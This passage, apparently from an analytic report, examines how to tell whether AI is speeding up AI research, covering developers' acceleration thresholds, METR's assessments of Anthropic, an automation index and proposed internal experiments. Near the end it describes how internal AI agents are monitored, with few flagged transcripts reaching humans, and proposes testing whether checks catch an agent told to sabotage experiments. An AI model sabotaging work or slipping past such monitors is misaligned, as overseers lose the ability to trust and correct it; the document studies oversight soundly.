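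This is a serious problem for claims about gradual acceleration, because stretching the top of the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. A sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If scores start rising twice as fast on a particular day, they will also start rising twice as fast on any smoothly stretched version of the scale. So the 2024 break probably reflects a real change in how models were improving on these benchmarks, unless the benchmarks changed at the same time. The break is weaker evidence of how much more useful the models became.

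For AI research, the index's scale can be tied to how much research a model makes possible. The value of a point would then be the amount it adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues need that amount to calibrate the feedback loop, and it can't be derived from capability scores alone.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Eight had experience with AI research or forecasting AI progress, and the other ten were superforecasters. METR describes the survey in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

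They forecast growth in effective compute. This is how many times the older model's compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms, if they had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a very demanding standard because growth is exponential. If efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 180-fold in two years and about six-million-fold in six. If the index kept gaining 6.5 points for each logarithmic unit, a threefold acceleration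 would raise it by about 100 points in two years, more than four times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Both groups thought this unlikely, with medians of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Both also doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much. They thought the most likely source of acceleration was post-training, the work that turns a model's initial training into useful abilities.

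METR also asked participants how their forecasts would change if AI reached particular milestones. If AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. Results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat people on those tasks by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

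The participants therefore thought that long, open-ended projects would be better evidence of future acceleration than short tasks with clear scores. They disagreed about the effects an acceleration would have. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including a year in which world energy use doubled, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Most experts assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but the superforecasters were divided.

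These forecasts are weak evidence. The sample was tiny, METR says the experts weren't representative of the field, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The participants answered before METR's study of Anthropic, which might change their forecasts, though a doubled pace over about a year is well short of a tripled pace over two years.

It might also be hard to agree on whether the event had happened, because someone would have to decide when two very different models perform equally well. METR proposed that an imaginary panel of experts would judge this by the models' economic value. The definition also includes growth from every cause, so a large enough increase in training compute would count as a threefold acceleration even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

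## The acceleration thresholds AI developers have set and how they judge them

An AI company that has promised to act if AI research accelerates has to decide for itself whether that has happened, whereas forecasters can leave the definition of a threefold acceleration to a hypothetical panel of experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for acceleration, but these are based on different measures, so a company could cross one developer's threshold while staying well below another's.

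### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for automated AI research and two ways to cross it. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would conclude that this had happened if all of the following were true:

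- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI help, and twice as fast as they ever did without such help over three or more generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

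OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do research better than human scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. These definitions may change, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

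The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

| Developer | What a model can do | Whether it can replace staff | How fast AI progresses |
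|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | | All research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Twice as fast, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Help like a research engineer (High) or outperform research scientists (Critical) | | Five times as fast for several months (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | | Any team working on AI, at about the same cost | "Substantially" faster |

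Suppose the imaginary laboratory's pace doubles from 17 index points a year to 34 because its researchers have learned to direct thousands of agents. Without the researchers, the agents would soon waste their compute on bad ideas. The laboratory would meet Anthropic's test for pace if the trend pointed to further acceleration, but it would be far from able to replace its staff. It would probably also reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level, though people could disagree because Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". It would not meet OpenAI's fivefold test, which would require 85 points a year.

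If a different laboratory developed agents that could replace its whole staff just as a chip shortage began, it might keep progressing at 17 points a year. It would still have crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the agents could replace its staff.

### What Anthropic means by a doubling

In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

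This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms. Training compute would still triple, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling research speed without extra experimental compute requires a researcher uplift of about 7.4. The 3.5-fold uplift that Kwa associates with Anthropic's threshold would double research speed, but in this example it would raise the overall pace only 1.5-fold, because half of the progress comes from training compute.

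Anthropic has changed the threshold several times. In March 2025 it compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, which it estimated at roughly 35-fold growth in effective compute a year. Doubling that pace meant about 1,000-fold growth a year. Some readers of the February 2026 version thought that doubling researchers' productivity might be enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress in overall capabilities.

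Under the July version, AI does not cross the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown, for example by keeping the imaginary laboratory's pace at 17 points a year when it would otherwise have dropped to 8. Anthropic reasons that whatever was slowing progress might go on cancelling out AI's help. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

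That is a reasonable way to look for self-sustaining acceleration, but it can miss acceleration that a temporary problem is holding back. If a year-long chip shortage had caused the slowdown, the laboratory's pace could jump as soon as the shortage ended. Anthropic could still act before then, because the threshold covers expected doublings as well as observed ones, but only if it correctly predicted how much the pace would rise.

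### A verdict based on 16 people

Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy also included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold. But it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the model had, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

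In its risk report that month, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff members. In a review published in May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and overly coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effects on their work.

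With 16 respondents, each answer shifts the result by more than six percentage points. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had agreed that the model couldn't do a certain job, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Coarse answer options also lose information. If respondents can only say whether a model could replace a researcher, they give the same answer for a model that does most of the job as for one that does none of it.

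Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a sample of only 16, this made the evidence look more reassuring than it was.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In that case, staff could correctly say that the model couldn't replace them even while it was helping them make progress dangerously fast. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

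Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But by May there was more evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Some of that evidence existed only because people had been using the model for months. A company doesn't have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model, let alone when it decides whether to use one internally.

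### From "well short" to "imminently"

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. It said the acceleration was mainly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. Kwa noted that he couldn't check this verdict because Anthropic hadn't published its method. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also judged that it was below the threshold.

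Anthropic's later estimates were closer to a doubling. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7-fold in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated about 1.9-fold. In the same week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files with the US markets regulator before selling shares to the public. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes this statement and argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

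| Date in 2026 | Basis | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a doubling |
| July | Claude Opus 5 system card | Below the threshold |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5-fold |
| By early November | Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7-fold |
| November | METR's assessment | About 1.9-fold |
| November | Anthropic's S-1 | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

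Anthropic went from well short of a doubling to close to one in about seven months. Some of the change may come from better measurement, since later estimates covered more models, including some that Anthropic hadn't released. Even so, a company that checked only every six months could have missed most of the change.

The Indian Express reports that METR measured Anthropic's pace by comparing how quickly scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The estimated speedup is 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only benchmark scores and is narrower than METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 for capabilities in general.

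No one has yet published a method for working out how much of the rise AI caused. Besides the company's compute figures, METR relied partly on interviews and informal polls. In these, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift would be 8, slightly more than the 7.4 needed for a doubling in Anthropic's example. But their estimates may be off by a very different amount, and the 12-fold figure describes a recent model, while the 1.9-fold figure covers a whole year.

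METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing all of it would let outsiders check METR's reasoning but might not settle how much AI contributed. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this uncertainty by requiring only that AI's role in the doubling be plausible. That standard is sensible when the cause is hard to prove and waiting for proof could be dangerous.

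### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its interval extends well above and below 2. Doubling is harder to reach when the pace is compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI. If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of that rise, as METR guesses, other causes alone would have raised it by 18%. The actual pace would then be 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI. To be twice the pace without AI, the actual pace would have to be about 2.4 times the old one.

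Taken literally, the central estimates leave Anthropic below its threshold on both comparisons. But Cotra has a good argument for the opposite conclusion, because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. In a summary of METR's findings quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish says the pace could by default accelerate further. A company that expects this has little reason to wait for its measured pace to rise from 1.9 to 2.

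Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report, and she was giving her own opinion. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop Anthropic from developing more capable models. Its policy would require an outside review of any risk report with important redactions. The company would delay development if it were clearly ahead of its competitors and couldn't make a strong case that it had contained the risk of a catastrophe, but only until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if all the competitors with similarly capable models had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. In other situations the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, which says it would strongly consider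 pausing in some of them.

### OpenAI's statements about Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places the model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model could reach that level without speeding up AI research, so the rating doesn't show how far OpenAI has progressed toward self-improvement.

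Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* addressed self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's statement that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. This claim is about whether AI can do research without people, so it would still be true of a company whose researchers were making progress five times as fast with AI help.

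Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, also reports that OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for each day of human work. This ratio does not by itself show that the High level has been met, although it seems to imply at least one assistant per researcher. The framework's test is how much the help is worth, and three days of an agent's work may be worth much less than one day of an experienced engineer's.

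### Early and late warnings

The main argument for a pace threshold is that it measures the speed of progress, which is what makes automated research dangerous. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly, including AI-assisted biological weapons. Safety researchers and governments would have less time to respond, whether the acceleration came from agents working alone or from people using them well. A pace threshold also covers the case that METR found missing from the February risk report, in which research speeds up greatly before AI can replace anyone.

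The threshold's main weakness is that it may give too little warning, because AI can change research a great deal before the overall pace doubles. Kwa thinks even the 3.5-fold uplift he associates with the threshold would require AI to do more than 90% of coding. If a company is adding chips, research can also speed up much further without crossing the threshold, which isn't meant to include the speedup from those chips.

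Measurement adds another delay. If the imaginary laboratory's pace doubled from 17 points a year to 34, its best model would score about four points above the old trend after three months, not much more than the margin of error on a single public score. After six months the gap would be 8.5 points, which would be hard to mistake for noise, but by then the laboratory would have made a year's progress in half a year. A company has more data about its own models than the public does, so it could notice sooner, but only after building and testing them.

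A higher threshold takes longer to cross. Suppose AI makes the imaginary laboratory's pace double every year, starting from 17 index points a year. The laboratory would cross a twofold threshold after one year and a fivefold one about 16 months later. In those 16 months its models would improve by about 74 points, roughly three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the fivefold pace also had to last several months, the models would improve even more before anyone declared the threshold crossed.

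OpenAI's April 2025 framework acknowledges this problem by describing the fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator and a research agent better than human scientists as a leading one. But such an agent would also be a late sign if people using weaker agents could speed up research first.

Earlier indicators have the opposite problem of triggering too soon. Merged code at Anthropic had more than doubled by the end of 2025, months before the company judged that its pace of progress was well short of double. Around the same time, it became hard to rule out that its models had reached its entry-level threshold. A company that imposed its strictest safety measures because of either indicator would have taken on most of their burden early, when it wasn't clear that AI was speeding up progress much.

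A developer that sets several thresholds doesn't have to choose between early and late warnings. Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safety measures. In the example where the pace doubles every year, the imaginary laboratory would reach 1.3 times its original pace after four and a half months. If that triggered an outside investigation and work on stronger security, the laboratory would have more than seven months to prepare before the pace doubled. A speed-up of 1.3 is hard to detect from scores alone, so an early threshold would also need other evidence, such as Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads.

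### Thresholds based on capability alone

OpenAI has instead proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers having to show that they have adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. This approach doesn't involve measuring a pace or deciding what caused it. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay from 22 November in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of AI progress. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested the thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

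OpenAI wants to base these thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity has no point at which a model has answered every question correctly.

However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because reasoning models have driven much of the recent progress. A company could make its models far better at research without moving closer to the next threshold. OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores have changed, but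 it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Capability thresholds would have an advantage if developers could agree on a better measure. A developer would need the same safeguards for a dangerous model whether or not AI had helped build it, and nobody would have to estimate what progress would have been without AI. Anthropic's entry-level threshold was also based on capability and became hard to assess, so developers would still need to use judgement.

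Developers would still need to know how fast they were progressing. If the thresholds were 20 index points apart, the imaginary laboratory would have about 14 months to prepare for each one at its original pace, seven months at twice that pace and less than three months at five times that pace. Safeguards that take a year to build would be ready in time only at the original pace.

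## Records and experiments inside a company that would separate the two

AI companies already hold much of the information that would show whether AI is speeding up their research or only their coding. As Anthropic wrote in June 2026, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published the fullest set of figures so far, including an index of how much of its research work Claude does.

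### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic calls these ratings "automation levels", which run from AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | People do the work and occasionally use AI to look things up |
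| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more worked solutions in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. At AL3, the AI writes most of the code and runs the tests while the researcher directs each stage. At AL4, the researcher asks the question and checks the answer. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would have to find the problem itself, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

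Epoch AI made its list of tasks because existing ones were too vague. For example, the US government's database of occupations describes one task of computer research scientists as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI rated its tasks by judgement, which it admits is quite subjective.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted the tasks under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

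Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it autonomously. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff similarly told METR in interviews that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

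Anthropic acknowledges that such an index has no standard method and that having AI judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A constant tendency to overrate Claude probably doesn't explain the rise, because it would have inflated February's figure too. But Claude might rate newer agents too highly because they describe their work more confidently. People could test for this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

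### Why the index doesn't measure speed

Even an accurate index would not show how large the speed-up is. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the imaginary laboratory's work, collaborates on 64% and makes no difference to the remaining 10%, measured by how long the work took without AI. The overall speed-up on this work depends on how much time Claude saves at each level.

| Speed-up where Claude leads | Speed-up where it collaborates | Overall speed-up |
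|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.7 |

The laboratory would publish the same index in all three cases. A task can also change level without getting much faster. If Claude used to do 75% of a task under close direction and now does 85% of it from a single request, the task moves from AL3 to AL4, although the person's share falls only from 25% to 15%.

Anthropic drew its list of tasks from work done in July, so the list includes jobs that staff took on only because Claude made them quick. Claude probably leads a larger share of those jobs than of the work staff were doing in 2024.

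The index could also rise slowly while research speeds up sharply. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single task only people can do may hold back all the others. If that task were the last 5% of the work, automating it would raise the index by only five points but could speed up research enormously.

The index gives useful early information about how far AI has spread through a company's research, but measuring the later links in the chain requires other records.

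### Time, money and improvements

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could track, covering how much research AI does, how fast AI improves, and how well people oversee the process. Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter list. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

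A company could test the link between faster tasks and researcher uplift by recording how its researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI tools and reviewing their output. Under Kwa's formulas, staff who merge eight times as much code spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 83% if it is 2. A few weeks of records could easily distinguish these cases.

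Kwa's estimate of uplift depends heavily on how much of the job was coding before AI. New records can't show that, so the company would have to reconstruct it from old calendars and code histories. Screen records also miss thinking that happens away from the computer, and staff may object to close monitoring. Time use can also change for reasons other than AI, such as a new company priority.

Spending records would test how much AI labour adds to research effort. Chan and colleagues propose a simple measure:

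capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose the imaginary laboratory spends $300 million on staff, $650 million on experiments and training, and $50 million on running AI agents, so its capital share is 70%. Spending another $200 million on agents would raise the share to 75%, but so would spending it on experiments, which may have nothing to do with automation.

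Counting the agents separately solves this problem. Their share of spending is then 21% in the first case and 4% in the second. The spending method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would put the strength of the feedback loop at 0.2–0.4 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. The split could still mislead if the price of running models changed or the agents wasted much of their compute. Chan and colleagues would also compare the compute a company uses for its own agents with what it uses to serve customers, since both can grow just because the company is growing.

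AI's share of adopted advances would show how much it contributes to better algorithms. For each change that enters the main training recipe, the company could record who proposed it, who developed and tested it, and how much compute it saves. AI's share depends heavily on whether the company counts the changes or weights them by compute saved. Suppose AI finds eight changes that each cut training compute by 1%, and people find two that each cut it by 20%. AI has found 80% of the changes but accounts for only 15% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

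Credit is also hard to assign when people and AI develop an idea together. And people might have found some of AI's improvements a month later, in which case AI saved only a month. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A record that weighted each improvement by the compute it saved would show when that changed.

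Algorithmic efficiency is the most direct measure of whether extra research effort produces better methods. Outsiders can only infer it, but the company can train models with last year's training recipe and this year's on the same hardware and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. It should do this at several scales, because a method may save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

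The drawback is the cost of training models the company will never release. Chan and colleagues also warn that a falling cost of reaching a fixed score doesn't show that the best achievable score is rising. A rise in efficiency also wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

Chan and colleagues' other proposals cover more of the chain, as the next table shows.

| Record | What it tests | How it could mislead |
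|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | The tasks are tidier than real research, and answers can leak into training data |
| Staff estimates of AI's help, by team | Researcher uplift | Staff may stop counting work that AI has taken over completely |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether research judgement still depends on people | Staff may play down AI's role, and good and bad decisions count equally |
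| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | How much research depends on human labour | AI can make people more valuable, so the company may hire more of them |
| Faults in AI's work, by level of review | Whether checking keeps up | Companies may define faults differently, and some faults appear much later |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | How much companies trust AI to act alone | Human approval may be a formality |

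Anthropic released figures on monitoring its AI agents alongside its index. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers. People therefore do little of the monitoring themselves, and the figures don't measure how many problems the automated part misses. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring that by telling an AI agent to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's checks catch it.

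They also recommend comparing how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps other teams, because safety research may be harder to speed up. According to Raj, Anthropic says that during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its research compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. That suggests AI-driven research there isn't skewed away from safety, but safety research can need a lot of human time and few chips, so compute is a poor guide to how fast it advances.

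### Experiments that could show cause

If research speeds up after a company gets better AI tools, the company can't tell from records alone whether the tools caused it or whether new staff, more chips or a lucky discovery did. To measure AI's effect, the company has to change how much AI help people get and keep everything else the same.

A company could give randomly chosen teams an older model for a month or two while the others use the newest one. Fewer people would probably refuse to take part than in METR's trials, because nobody would have to work without AI. The experiment would also measure how much research effort rises when models improve, which the feedback loop depends on.

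Suppose the newer model scores six points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and teams that use it find 1.4 times as many validated improvements as teams using the older model with the same compute. Each point then adds about 5.6% to research effort, well short of the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. To reach 15%, the teams with the newer model would have to find about 2.5 times as many improvements. Even a fairly small trial should detect a difference that large.

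Anthropic's staff have already made claims that this design could test. According to The Indian Express, they reported a 12-fold gain with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures were right, people who went back to Mythos 5 would get half as much done. Validated improvements could fall by less, since a shortage of chips might already be limiting them. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because they had put little effort into them.

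The trial would slow some teams down, which a company in a close race may not accept. It would also have biases:

- Teams with the older model would still benefit from code and discoveries that others had produced with the newer one, so the trial would understate the difference.
- Staff would probably notice which model they had, and those with the older one might work less enthusiastically.
- Some might save their most suitable projects for when they got the newer model back, as developers held back tasks in METR's trial.

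Staggering access to a new model takes fewer resources. The company gives the model to a few randomly chosen teams first, then to more teams every few weeks until everyone has it. At each stage, it compares the teams that have the model with those still waiting. The order has to be random because the teams that ask for early access are likely to gain the most from it.

The main difficulty is that the trial would have little time. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. A company releasing models internally at that rate would have only a month or two before the next one disrupted the comparison. Many research projects take longer than that, and teams need time to learn to use a new model well, so the trial would mostly measure the effect on quick projects.

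To find out whether chips or labour limit research more, a company could randomly assign both to teams, extending Ho and Whitfill's proposal for compute. This would take many teams because research output varies so much. If similar teams typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65, the company would need about 24 teams in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold effect, and about 118 in each for a 1.2-fold effect. Measuring whether extra agents help more when a team also has extra chips would take four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

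The company could get a rough answer much sooner by asking each research manager how much faster their team would progress with twice the staff, or with twice the compute. If the typical answers were 1.3 times and 1.4 times, the elasticities would be about 0.38 for staff and 0.49 for compute. Managers make similar judgements whenever they plan a budget, but they may exaggerate the value of whichever resource they hope to get. The company could check their accuracy by comparing earlier predictions with what happened to teams that got more staff or compute.

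Chan and colleagues also propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, human help would no longer add anything on those tasks. Such trials need expensive experts, and results are hard to compare across years because each trial recruits different people.

### Two laboratories with the same rise in code

At two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, engineers now merge eight times as much code as before. Each laboratory's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and each still has enough experimental compute for ten large tests a quarter.

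At Alder, AI agents repeat small experiments to rule out lucky results, and help researchers choose which ideas to test at scale. Eight in ten large tests now succeed, up from three. At Birch, the extra code goes into longer programs, more dashboards and many more small experiments, but still only three in ten large tests succeed. A comment on Kwa's analysis of the eightfold figure describes a similar pattern in product development, where a team can test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

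The next table uses the report's earlier formula for the capabilities index, assuming that each successful test adds as much to algorithmic efficiency as before.

| Record | Both laboratories before | Alder now | Birch now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Successful large tests per quarter, on the same compute | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Pace of progress, in index points a year | 17 | 29 | 17 |
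| Months needed to gain ten index points | 7.1 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

Alder's models now improve about 1.7 times as fast as before, while Birch's improve at the same pace. Both laboratories could report the same automation index if agents did the same share of the work at each.

It helps to have both the number of successful tests and the time needed for a fixed gain, because either can improve misleadingly while the other doesn't. Alder could increase the number of successes by splitting one discovery into several small ones, but its models wouldn't improve any faster. It could shorten the time needed to gain ten points by doing bigger training runs or training on problems similar to the tests, without finding more improvements with the same experimental compute.

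### When the difference would count as a crossing

Three months of faster progress wouldn't be enough to show a lasting speed-up, because it could be a temporary burst. In the earlier apple-picking example, the laboratory switches from agents to people after 1.8 months. It finds 41 improvements in the first three months, compared with 26 for people alone, which looks like a 1.6-fold speed-up. In the next three months it finds only 15, compared with 19 for people alone, because it has already found many of the easy ones.

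The comparison also needs a baseline that the company can't choose afterwards. Infobae reports that METR warned Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR also warned that its index covers work that is easy to check and so may overstate how much the models improved.

A reasonable rule would be that a laboratory has crossed a threshold if:

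- validated improvements per unit of experimental compute have risen, and the time needed for a fixed capability gain has fallen far enough to show a speed-up of the size agreed in advance;
- both changes have lasted at least two quarters and two successive models;
- randomly chosen teams lose much of the gain when they go back to an older model;
- outsiders have confirmed all this from the original records.

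If Alder met these conditions, it would have crossed a 1.5-fold threshold but not a twofold one. Birch wouldn't have crossed either, however much code it merged. The first good quarter should still prompt an outside investigation. Meeting the rule would show that AI caused the acceleration. The test for self-sustaining acceleration is stricter and, in the six-point example, would require a 2.5-fold difference between teams with the newer and older models.

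### Who could check the records

METR's work at Anthropic shows why outside checking matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to examine what the company had told the public in August. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

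Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report on acceleration, but METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether any findings depended on the missing evidence. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them.

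In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators to work inside the company. Raj reports that their job would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measurements. McCandlish says this is separate from METR's 11-week assessment.

Evaluators who stayed longer could do things that are difficult in a short visit, such as setting the baseline before anyone knew the results and making sure that teams really were chosen at random. They could also pick ten claimed improvements at random and ask the company to train models with and without each one. If 30% of all the claimed improvements did nothing, the sample would include at least one of those about 97% of the time. Evaluators will be much more useful if they can choose which records to examine and publish conclusions that the company dislikes.

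Independence matters because companies could benefit from errors in either direction. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, might want to appear to be improving quickly.

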